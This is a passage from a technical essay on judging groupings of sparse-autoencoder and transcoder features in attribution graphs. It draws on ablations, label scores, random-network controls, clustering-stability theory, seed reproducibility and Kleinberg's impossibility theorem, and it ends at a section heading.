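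Ablating a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" instead of "Austin", at 93.4%. Ablating the same group had a matching effect on the other two questions reported in detail. The model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento" at 87.1%, and "Georgia" instead of "Atlanta" at 96.5%. Ablating a group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" (presumably the start of "Oklahoma City") rose to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. So one group seems to matter for giving a capital at all, and another for giving the capital of the right state, which fits the two-step account well.

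Of the 25 groups ablated on the Dallas question, 22 had very little effect, leaving "Austin" between 94% and 98.4%. Many of these have labels about other places, such as "Iowa Cedar Rapids" or "Hawaii Hilo", so we would expect a small effect.

Other results fit less well. Ablating the group "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, compared with about 93% or 94% after most other ablations, a much smaller effect than ablating "Dallas Texas" had. The model may get from Los Angeles to California by several routes, or the group may be missing some of its members. On the Atlanta question, the model's top answer is usually "Georgia", with "Atlanta" second at about a third. Ablating "Georgia Savannah" cut "Atlanta" to 5.5% but raised "Georgia" to 75.8%, which is odd because the group's description mentions promoting both. Ablating a group labeled "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the top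 answer, as the label would suggest.

The average silhouette over 64 groups can't show which of them will behave like "Dallas Texas" and which like "Los Angeles California". It also averages over all neurons, including the many that barely affect the answer, so it can be low even if a few groups matter a great deal.

Arora and colleagues report ablations only for the grouping they chose, so a higher silhouette could still be a useful guide. To find out, someone would have to ablate the groups from all nine variants and check whether those with better silhouettes gave more predictable results.

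### Scoring the label

Label scores are based on the idea that if a group is a unit, someone should be able to say what it does. Usually one language model writes a description of the group, and a second uses that description to predict something about the group's members. The score is high if the predictions are accurate.

The score depends on who writes the description as well as on the group. Arora and colleagues had an expert and a language model each describe eight groups that researchers had made by hand for the Dallas question. A second language model then predicted the groups' profiles from the descriptions alone. For attribution profiles, the average correlation between predicted and real values was 0.78 with the expert's descriptions and 0.77 with the model's. For contribution profiles, the figures were 0.65 and 0.81. But for the group "say Austin", the expert's description of the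 inputs scored 0.67 and the model's scored 0.44, so a low score may only mean that the description was poor.

Patel and colleagues use label scores to compare whole groupings. In their pipeline, GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five texts that activate it, together with the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The same model then proposes groups for the 50 most influential features, assigns the remaining features in batches, and finally merges, renames or drops groups. To evaluate the result, they use two tests:

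- **Feature detection.** A language model sees the description of a group and ten feature descriptions, and has to pick the one that belongs to the group.
- **Text detection.** It sees the description of a group and ten short texts, and has to pick the five that activate features in the group.

They ran both tests on 15 graphs that people had already annotated.

| Groups | Features per group | Feature detection | Text detection |
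|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, top 100 features | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Automatic, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

The scores clearly separate sensible groups from random ones. The pipeline's apparent advantage over human annotators on feature detection is doubtful, because the pipeline forms its groups by comparing feature descriptions, and feature detection checks whether those same descriptions fit together. On text detection, which uses the texts themselves, people and the pipeline score about the same. With Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups score about one percentage point higher.

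In both tests, the wrong options are features that the grouping left out. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, so the leftovers probably included some that would have fitted their groups, which made the test harder. When the pipeline sorts every feature in the graph, it groups about 208 and leaves mostly irrelevant ones, which are easy to rule out. This difference could explain much of the rise to 93.4%. The wrong options also never come from another group, so the tests provide little evidence about where one group should end and the next begin. If a researcher merged "Texas" with "capital", a description that covered both could still distinguish the members from the leftovers, and the score might hardly change.

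### Capitals and sums

The capitals task is a harder test because each question has a known middle step, a US state in 50 questions and a country in the other 50. Patel and colleagues' pipeline missed only three of these 100 steps. For two of them, the graph contained suitable features that the pipeline had not grouped, and for the third it contained no suitable features.

GPT-5 mini's input includes the original prompt and the traced model's three most likely next tokens, so it can infer that Texas is the missing link and look for matching features. But its instructions are to take group names from the feature descriptions, not the prompt, and it evidently doesn't find the middle step every time. The effects of suppressing or doubling the middle-step groups also don't depend on GPT-5 mini's judgment, and they appeared even on questions the traced model initially got wrong.

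Patel and colleagues' pipeline did much worse on arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds using one pathway that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 sums with two- and three-digit numbers and got 1,885 groups. A language model then sorted the groups by name, classing 65% as representing surface tokens, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29% as promoting some number. Only 12 groups, fewer than 1%, had names that described anything like a step in addition.

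The label scores did not show this. On 20 of the arithmetic graphs, feature detection was 87% and text detection was 70%. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, and that a coherent group may not reveal anything about the mechanism. They also found groups called "year digits" and "plus as 'at least'". It is hard to think of a method of addition that would have these as steps, even though Gemma-2-2B, the model they studied, might add differently from Haiku.

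The descriptions are a likely cause. In ordinary text, a feature that helps add numbers may be most active on dates or prices, and someone who reads only those texts will call it a date or price feature. The pipeline also ignores a feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its edges to other features. *ADAG*'s profiles contain more of this information. Arora and colleagues found that the eight tokens just before a neuron fires are enough to explain its activity well only in the first three layers of Llama, so a description based on short excerpts will often miss what drives a neuron. Birardi and Paulo's probe prompts also give a better idea of what a feature does, because they test how it responds when the prompt changes.

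The grouping also depends on the choice of features. Patel and colleagues repeated the capitals task on Gemma's raw MLP neurons, using the same instructions for describing and grouping them. With transcoder features, the pipeline placed 60.2% of features in groups, or about 27 of 45 per graph. With neurons, it placed 21.6%, or about 32 of 148. For the question about the state containing Burlington, it found a "Vermont" group with transcoder features but not with neurons. For a question about Wilmington, which is in Delaware, the groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey appeared only with transcoder features.

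Both runs used the same model and prompts, so the computation was the same. The neurons may well carry information about Vermont that doesn't show up when someone describes them one at a time, as we would expect if many of them are polysemantic. Or the neat "Vermont" group may come partly from the transcoder. We can't tell which from label scores, because sets of pieces that are easier to describe score higher.

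### Good labels in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that features from a network that had learned nothing often get good label scores too, which is worrying. They trained sparse autoencoders on several models from Pythia, a family of open models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In some versions they replaced every weight with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In others they kept the original token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token, or used the model's state before training.

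A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used each description to classify whether the marked tokens in a text were the ones on which the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

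The features show how this can happen. In a random network, one feature from a middle layer is active on the word "small", and one from a later layer is active on the word "tasks". A random network scrambles its input but preserves a lot of information about which token is present, and a dictionary can recover that information. These features are easy to describe because each is active on a single word.

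Heap and colleagues found a difference between the dictionary features of trained and random models that the average label score does not show. They measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grows in later layers, and some features are active on many different tokens and still have accurate descriptions. Features in random models stay tied to one or a few tokens.

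They tested single features, but the result should also apply to groups. Four of the "capital" features in the Dallas graph respond most strongly to the exact word "capital". A group of such features would be easy to describe whether or not the network could answer a question about capitals. The random groups in Patel and colleagues' table are a weaker control because they consist of shuffled features from a trained model, so comparing against them mostly tests whether the members of a group have something in common.

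In a later experiment, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained model but made part of the dictionary random. It trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with either the features' directions or the patterns that activate them fixed at random values. In a milder version, the directions could move only a little from a random start. The partly random dictionaries had label scores of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They were also about equally good for making targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72), so the problem extends beyond labels. The parts that weren't fixed could still learn, and may have made up for much of the damage. But if the scores measured the features' exact directions, fixing those directions at random should have lowered the scores far more.

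Nobody seems to have run this check on supernodes, though it would be simple. A researcher could build attribution graphs with a partly random dictionary, group the features in the usual way, and see whether a well-labelled "Texas" group still appears. If it did, its good label would not be evidence that the dictionary had found the components the model uses. Randomising the whole language model would be less informative, because a random model produces no sensible answer to trace.

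## Does a grouping that survives resampling reflect something real?

A quality score rates one grouping of one set of features. Researchers can also repeat the analysis with slightly different data and check whether the same groups come back. Statisticians have studied this test closely for ordinary clustering and found that it works less well than it sounds. The reasoning behind it is that groups should recur across samples if they reflect real structure, but not if they arose by chance.

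### Measuring stability

In *Clustering stability*, a 2010 overview of the theory, von Luxburg describes the usual procedure:

1. Make several altered copies of the data, for example by drawing random subsamples or adding a little noise.
2. Run the same algorithm on each copy, with the same number of groups $k$.
3. Measure the distance between every two of the resulting groupings.
4. Average the distances.

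With $B$ copies and groupings $C_1, \dots, C_B$, the instability is

$$\text{Instab}(k) = \frac{1}{B^2} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \sum_{b'=1}^{B} d(C_b, C_{b'}).$$

Someone who doesn't know how many groups to use can repeat this for several values of $k$ and choose the one with the lowest instability.

The distance $d$ has to ignore the names of the groups, since an algorithm may call the same group 1 on one run and 2 on the next. The minimal matching distance does this by trying every way $\pi$ of renaming the groups in the second grouping and keeping the best:

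$$d(C, C') = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{C(x_i) \neq \pi(C'(x_i))\}.$$

The result is the share of the $n$ items that the two groupings place differently. For example, suppose three runs sort six features into two groups:

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | $e$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second run | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

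The labels from the first two runs differ for five of the six features. If we swap the label names in the second run, only $c$ differs, so the distance is 1/6. The first and third runs agree exactly. Four of the nine terms in the double sum are therefore 1/6 and the rest are zero, which gives an instability of about 0.07.

Instability tends to rise with $k$ even when the data contain no clusters, as von Luxburg shows with points spread evenly over a square. The renaming step is part of the reason. With two groups, some renaming always makes at least half the items agree, so the distance can't exceed 0.5. With ten groups, renaming guarantees agreement on only a tenth of the items, so the limit on the distance rises to 0.9. More groups also mean more boundaries, so more items lie close enough to a boundary to switch sides.

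To correct for this, some researchers divide the instability by the value that the same procedure gives on data without clusters, which they can make by shuffling each coordinate separately across the items. Suppose the instability is 0.08 for two groups and 0.10 for three, but the shuffled data give 0.10 and 0.20. The ratios are 0.8 and 0.5, so three groups now look better. Others shuffle the group labels instead. Von Luxburg reports that this kind of normalisation often made no difference in practice, but adds that nobody had studied it thoroughly.

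The size of the alteration matters too. If the copies are almost identical to the original data, any algorithm will look stable, but changing the data too much may destroy the real structure. Von Luxburg says this trade-off is hard to quantify.

### Stable but wrong

Many clustering algorithms search for the grouping that minimises some objective, such as the average squared distance from each item to the centre of its group in k-means. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) proved that if the objective has a unique best solution for the whole population, an algorithm that finds the best solution for each sample becomes perfectly stable as the samples grow.

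A large sample closely resembles the population, so its best grouping is close to the population's best grouping. The best groupings of two large samples are therefore close to each other. The proof does not require the best grouping to correspond to real clusters.

Ben-David and colleagues give the example of points spread evenly between 0 and 1. There are no clusters, but for every $k$ there is a unique best solution, which cuts the interval into $k$ equal pieces. With enough data, k-means is therefore stable for every $k$.

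A grouping can also be stable when the data has clusters but $k$ is wrong. Suppose three tight clusters of equal size lie at 0, 4 and 14 on a line, and we set $k = 2$. Merging the clusters at 0 and 4 gives an average squared distance to the group centers of about 2.7, while merging those at 4 and 14 gives about 16.7. The algorithm will merge the first two on every large sample. Similarly, if "Texas" features resemble "California" features more than they resemble "capital" features, an algorithm that has to form two groups could merge the two states every time.

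If the three clusters were instead at the corners of an equilateral triangle, there would be three equally good ways to merge two of them, and chance differences between samples would determine which two were merged. Two samples would disagree two-thirds of the time, and each disagreement would put a third of the items in different groups, so the instability would be about 0.22. Two is the wrong number of groups in both arrangements, but the grouping is unstable only in the symmetric one.

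A grouping can be stable even when it has too many groups. Ben-David and colleagues consider data spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, and ask k-means for three groups. Splitting the left interval is as good as splitting the right one, so k-means is unstable. If the right interval holds slightly more of the data, splitting it becomes the single best solution, and k-means becomes stable. Since real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, Ben-David and colleagues conclude that stability is not a good tool for choosing the number of clusters. Their results also cover spectral clustering, the method that *ADAG* uses to group neurons.

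### Instability in practice

The theorem assumes that the algorithm always finds the best solution, but in practice k-means often doesn't. Depending on where its centres start, it can stop at a grouping that no small step would improve, even though a much better one exists. Von Luxburg argues that this flaw makes stability more informative.

If the true clusters are far apart and each starts with at least one centre, k-means centres tend to stay in the clusters where they began. With the right $k$, each cluster has one centre and every run gives the same grouping. If $k$ is one too high, the extra centre lands in different clusters on different runs, so the cluster that gets split varies. Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg proved this in 2009 for two well-separated bell-shaped clusters on a line. With three centres, k-means splits one cluster in about half the runs and the other cluster in the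 rest.

This argument doesn't work when $k$ is too small. Von Luxburg describes three clusters at three corners of a rectangle and runs k-means with two groups. When the clusters are equal in size, the algorithm nearly always merges the same two. When one cluster holds 60% of the data and the others 20% each, which two it merges varies from run to run.

Instability also depends on where the boundaries between groups fall. In *Relating clustering stability to properties of cluster boundaries*, Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that if there is a unique best solution, the share of the data close to its boundaries limits how high the instability can be. High instability therefore suggests that the boundaries cut through dense regions. Boundaries can also cut through dense regions when instability is low, although von Luxburg considers the known examples of this artificial.

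An unstable grouping is suspect, but a stable one may still have too few groups. Von Luxburg also warns that these conclusions apply when there are around ten true clusters, not around a hundred. *ADAG* has 64 groups, which is closer to a hundred.

*Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to detect too few groups. It defines a good grouping as one that is stable and contains no group that can be split in a stable way. It scores a grouping by subtracting the average stability of splits within the groups from the stability of the whole grouping. If data with three clusters is divided into two groups, the whole grouping is stable, but so is a split of the group that merges two clusters, which lowers the score. With three groups, no group has a stable split.

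They add noise to the data because they expect resampling to be uninformative on large datasets. People who use k-means usually run it many times from well-chosen starting points and keep the best result. Used this way, k-means behaves much like the ideal algorithm in the theorem, and the instability that von Luxburg relies on mostly disappears.

Mourer and colleagues tested k-means on 73 artificial datasets. Different versions of their index found the true number of clusters in 48 to 56 of them. The best distance-based index found it in 53, the silhouette in 46, and two older stability methods in 45 and 20. On five datasets with no clusters, their index selected a single group every time. They had chosen datasets on which the algorithms could find good groupings, so features from a language model might be harder.

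Their extra requirement would help show whether a "Texas" group really contains two things, but it could also break up a correct group. A larger version of the earlier split pair, clustered by the texts that activate its features, could split very stably into cities and senators, even though later layers use only the sum. Conversely, the echo pair passes both parts of the definition because its two features are always equally active, even though one feature does nothing.

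We also can't use stability to choose a similarity measure. If we group features once by their inputs and once by their effects, the two groupings may be completely different even though both are perfectly stable.

### What researchers can vary

In clustering theory, a new sample means new items to cluster. Someone grouping model features can vary at least four things, and varying each one tests a different claim.

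Using a new set of prompts changes the measured similarities between features, so it acts more like adding noise than like drawing a new sample of items. For instance, a researcher could regroup the neurons in *ADAG* using random halves of the prompts to see whether a group depends on a few unusual prompts. Birardi and Paulo build a similar check into their method, leaving a feature ungrouped if its role or name is consistent on fewer than 60% of the probe prompts. Their groups should therefore be fairly stable across those probes, but they did not measure how much the groups change when the thresholds change.

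Training a second dictionary with a different random seed produces a new set of features from the same model. If a group doesn't reappear, it is probably an artifact of the first dictionary's training and not part of the model. Comparing groupings is harder across dictionaries than across prompts, because the minimal matching distance requires both groupings to contain the same items. A researcher must first match the features of the two dictionaries, or instead compare what the groups do.

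A group of features that appears at only one dictionary size may result from how finely that dictionary divides the model's activity.

If a language model describes or groups the features, repeating that step with another model tests whether the groups depend on the first model's judgement. Agreement is fairly weak evidence that the groups are real, since two language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Patel and colleagues tried three judges, but the judge affects only a group's score, not its membership.

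Most of the published evidence concerns seeds and sizes, and it is about single features.

### The same model, a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights. An algorithm then paired each feature in one autoencoder with exactly one in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall.

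A feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this standard, and only 30% did in a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

Training more dictionaries helped only a little. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these features were easy to describe. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label score was 0.865, but its similarity to the feature it was paired with in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

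Smaller dictionaries are much more consistent across seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares seeds at three dictionary sizes, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) compares them for a dictionary of only 15 features, trained on whole sentences from a reasoning model.

| Source | Features in dictionary | Matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason* | 15 | 93.3% |
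| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 91.8% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The models and matching rules differ between sources, but the trend also holds within the studies that tried several sizes. Overlap also depends on the type of dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an older training method that penalises the total activation than with TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero.

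In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and measured how often each feature reappeared in the others. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in at most 5%.

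Removing unstable features damaged the model's next-token predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Descriptions of unstable features also mentioned word fragments more often than descriptions of stable ones (39% against 11%). If unstable features also have less effect in other models, a supernode might lose many of its members when the seed changes but keep most of its effect.

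Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, even though features from the random model could still get high label scores. So comparing seeds can reveal a failure that label scores don't.

Two features with matching directions can have different effects, because they can add the same vector in different places. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each setting, Li took 2,560 matched pairs, ablated one feature and then its partner, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

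Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when the second dictionary had random directions or when Li shuffled the partners. A simple rule that required decoder directions to have a similarity of at least 0.96 predicted the result for at least 96.6% of pairs. If language models behave like these vision models, the usual threshold of 0.7 may therefore count many pairs as matches even though their effects differ.

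### Larger and smaller dictionaries

If feature splitting were the only difference between large and small dictionaries, researchers could recover the coarse features by grouping the fine ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from earlier work in which a feature for base64 text splits into three in a larger dictionary, one active on letters, one on digits and one on encoded ASCII text.

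But Leask and colleagues found two other kinds of change. They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features duplicated information in the smaller dictionary, so adding them made its reconstructions worse unless the researchers removed their counterparts. Others improved the reconstructions because they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-feature one. One of these was active on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3, so no regrouping of that dictionary's features would produce a "make sure" group.

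Some features in the larger dictionaries also resembled several features in the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two at a time. A larger dictionary could have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use one at a time. Because training rewards using few features at a time, it favours the nine combinations, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

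To look for such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four of them to represent each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. The parts explained about 55% of the variance in the directions, leaving nearly half unexplained.

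Features that represent combinations are a serious problem for any method that puts each feature in exactly one group, because "blue square" belongs with both the other blue features and the other squares. Suppose nine features cover every combination of three colours and three shapes, and each feature's direction is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. If the colour and shape directions are all equally long and at right angles to one another, k-means with three groups has exactly two best solutions, one by colour and one by shape. Repeated runs could alternate between them, and each switch would move six of the nine features to a different group. A researcher might then reject both groupings as unstable, although both are correct.

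Comparing dictionaries trained from different seeds would not expose the combinations. If the training objective favours "blue square", the dictionary from every seed may well contain it, for the same reason that k-means merges the same two clusters on every sample. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes is a better test for this kind of bias.

A related problem is absorption. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from Chanin and colleagues, in which a dictionary has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific feature for the word "lion". The general feature may stay inactive on "lion" because the specific one already covers it. Similarly, if a "Dallas" feature carried some of the information that the city is in Texas, a general "Texas" feature might stay inactive on the word "Dallas". The boundary between the "Dallas" and "Texas" groups would then depend on how much the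 specific feature had absorbed. But absorption probably doesn't explain most of the differences between seeds, because it gets worse with longer training, while Paulo and Belrose found that longer training makes dictionaries agree more.

### Features near the cutoff

An attribution graph includes only active features, so small differences in activity can change which features are available to group. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, November 2026) measured how much this matters for TopK autoencoders. The main dictionaries, for Pythia-70M, keep the 16 highest-scoring of 32,768 features at each token and set the rest to zero. If a feature is just below the cutoff, a tiny increase in its score can make its value jump from zero to a substantial level.

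Li set one active feature to zero and checked which features were active in the next layer's dictionary. In five pairs of public dictionaries, the set of active features changed in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left the set accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in feature values. An ordinary attribution graph keeps the original set of features, so it misses these changes. For the main pair, the typical error in the graph's predicted feature values was 74% of the size of the true change. Reselecting the active features after the predicted change cut the error to 12%.

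The model seems to change less than the list of active features. Li used both sets of predictions to estimate how an intervention would affect the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The graph with the better feature predictions did worse, with an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the other graph. The dictionary's cutoff largely causes the jumps. The activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct changes in the opposite direction and cancels much of their effect.

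The cutoff also makes graphs from different seeds look less alike. Li trained dictionaries on the same layers from six seeds and tried to rebuild one seed's graph from another's, writing each feature direction as a combination of a few directions from the other dictionary. On a scale where 1 is a perfect copy, the result was 0.85 when the second graph included all its features, but 0.47 with only the active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%.

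A "Texas" supernode could therefore lose members between seeds because some fell just below the cutoff. How often this happens probably depends on the type of dictionary. In a pair of autoencoders that keep every feature with a positive score, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change in feature values.

### Are groups more reproducible than their members?

Nobody seems to have measured whether supernodes reappear across seeds more reliably than the features inside them. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, suggests only that broader semantic clusters "may remain more consistent".

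There are good reasons to expect a grouping that survives resampling to reflect something real. Suppose one dictionary has separate features for the cities and people of Texas, while another has separate features for the north and south of the state. No feature in one dictionary would match a feature in the other, but the total activity of the two "Texas" groups could be nearly identical.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that their unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together spanned similar sets of directions in every dictionary. To see how this could happen, they built artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. They recovered the plane more reliably than the 20 individual features in it, which reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

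Li's comparison of graphs is also encouraging. Matching features one to one reproduced only 0.22 of another seed's whole graph, while combinations of a few features reproduced 0.57. Only about 20% of the decoder directions had a good single match in the other dictionary.

Neither study tested named groups, though. Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries have about 1,600 unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, whereas a hand-made supernode often has about five members. Li chose each combination to reproduce a feature from the other dictionary. A researcher who makes a supernode chooses its members without seeing the second dictionary, so a good match would be more impressive but is less likely.

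Larger groups can also look more reproducible just because of their size. If one group contained every feature, its total contribution would be the dictionary's whole reconstruction. Two good dictionaries reconstruct the same activations, so this group would reappear almost perfectly from any seed, but we would learn nothing from it about how the model works. Even random groups might look more reproducible as they grew, because differences between individual features would partly cancel.

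A fair test would need to control for group size. A researcher could train two transcoders from different seeds, trace the same prompts with both, and group each transcoder's features separately by the same method. For each pair of groups with the same name, they could compare the total vector each group adds to the model's activity and the effect of ablating it. They could then repeat these comparisons for single matched features and for random groups with the same number of features in the same layers. If the two "Texas" groups agreed much better than the random groups, size alone could not explain the agreement.

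## What do the impossibility theorems for clustering rule out?

Besides testing groupings for stability, theorists have tried to judge clustering methods by listing properties that any good method should have. The best-known result comes from *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002), which proved that no method can have three reasonable-looking properties at once. This result is much narrower than a proof that there is no right way to group features.

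### Three axioms

Kleinberg considers methods that receive the distances between items, and nothing else, and return a partition. The distance between two different items must be positive and the same in both directions. Write $d$ for the full set of distances and $f(d)$ for the partition that the method returns. Kleinberg's axioms are:

- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the partition unchanged, so $f(\alpha d) = f(d)$. Switching from miles to kilometres should make no difference.
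- **Richness.** For every possible partition of the items, there are some distances for which the method returns it.
- **Consistency.** Suppose the method returns a partition, and someone then changes the distances so that none within a group grows and none between groups shrinks. The method must return the same partition again.

Consistency is not the same as stability. It concerns changes that all favour the existing groups, while a stability test uses random changes.

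### The proof

Two items have only one distance between them and two possible partitions, together or apart. Rescaling can turn any positive distance into any other, so a scale-invariant method must return the same partition for all of them. It can never return the other partition, which violates richness.

With three or more items, the proof also needs consistency. Two numbers $a < b$ form a forcing pair for a partition if the method returns that partition whenever items in the same group are all at most $a$ apart and items in different groups are all at least $b$ apart.

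If a method is consistent, every partition it can return has a forcing pair. Suppose it returns partition $P$ for the distances $d$. Choose $a$ no larger than the smallest within-group distance in $d$, and $b$ no smaller than the largest between-group distance, with $a < b$. Then take any distances that are at most $a$ within the groups of $P$ and at least $b$ between them. Compared with $d$, no within-group distance has grown and no between-group distance has shrunk, so by consistency the method still returns $P$.

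The next step is to show that a consistent and scale-invariant method can never return both a partition and a refinement of it, which is a partition that splits some of its groups further. Suppose a method could return a fine partition with the groups "Texas", "California" and "capital", and also a coarse one that merges the two states. Say that the forcing pair is 1 and 4 for the fine partition, and 2 and 3 for the coarse one. Consider these distances:

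| Pair of features | Distance | Distance doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the same fine group | 0.5 | 1 |
| One in "Texas", one in "California" | 2 | 4 |
| One in a state group, one in "capital" | 3 | 6 |

In the middle column, distances within the coarse groups are at most 2 and distances between them are 3, so the method must return the coarse partition. In the last column, distances within the fine groups are 1 and distances between them are at least 4, so it must return the fine partition. But the last column is the middle one multiplied by two, so a scale-invariant method would return the same partition for both.

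The same construction works for any forcing pairs. Let $(a_0, b_0)$ be the fine partition's pair and $(a_1, b_1)$ the coarse one's. Set the three distances to

$$\frac{a_0 a_1}{b_0}, \qquad a_1, \qquad b_1.$$

The first is smaller than $a_1$, so these distances force the coarse partition. Multiplying all three by $b_0/a_1$ gives

$$a_0, \qquad b_0, \qquad \frac{b_0 b_1}{a_1}.$$

The third is larger than $b_0$, so the new distances force the fine partition.

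The partitions that a consistent and scale-invariant method can return always form an antichain, meaning that none of them refines another. The collection of all partitions is not an antichain, since the partition with every item in its own group refines the one with all items together. So such a method can't return every partition, which means it isn't rich.

### Keeping two of the three

Kleinberg also showed that any two of the axioms are compatible when there are at least three items. His examples are versions of single linkage, a method that starts with every item on its own and links pairs of items, closest first. Its groups are the sets of items connected by links, directly or through other items. The method needs a stopping rule, because otherwise all the items would end up in one group.

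| Method | Scale-invariant | Rich | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single linkage, stop at $k$ groups | Yes | No | Yes |
| Single linkage, link only pairs within a fixed distance $r$ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Single linkage, link only pairs within a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest distance | Yes | Yes | No |
| k-means | Yes | No | No |

The first rule can't return a partition with any other number of groups. The second gives different results in miles and kilometres, because $r$ stays the same when the distances change. The online exposition *Kleinberg's Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* gives a counterexample for the third. When $\alpha$ is one half and three features are all at distance 1 from one another, the cutoff is 0.5, so each feature forms its own group. If two of them move apart to distance 2, the cutoff rises to 1 and all three features join a single group.

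K-means satisfies fewer of Kleinberg's axioms than any of these rules. It isn't rich because it only considers partitions into $k$ groups, and Kleinberg proved that it isn't consistent either. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (Kłopotek and Kłopotek, 2018) points out that one of the most widely used clustering algorithms would therefore not count as a clustering method under these axioms.

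For example, suppose ten "Texas" features, five about cities and five about senators, are all at distance 2 from one another, and a "capital" feature is at distance 3 from each of them. With two groups, the best k-means solution puts the "capital" feature in its own group. The total squared distance from the features to their group centres is 18, compared with 20.5 for the next-best grouping.

Now suppose the five city features become almost identical to one another, and so do the five senator features, while all other distances stay the same. Only distances within the "Texas" group have shrunk, so a consistent method would keep the grouping. But the grouping's total is now about 10, and the total would be only about 7.5 if the cities were on their own and the "capital" feature were with the senators. K-means picks the lower total, so making the "Texas" group's members more alike would cause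 it to break up the group.

### Is consistency a fair requirement?

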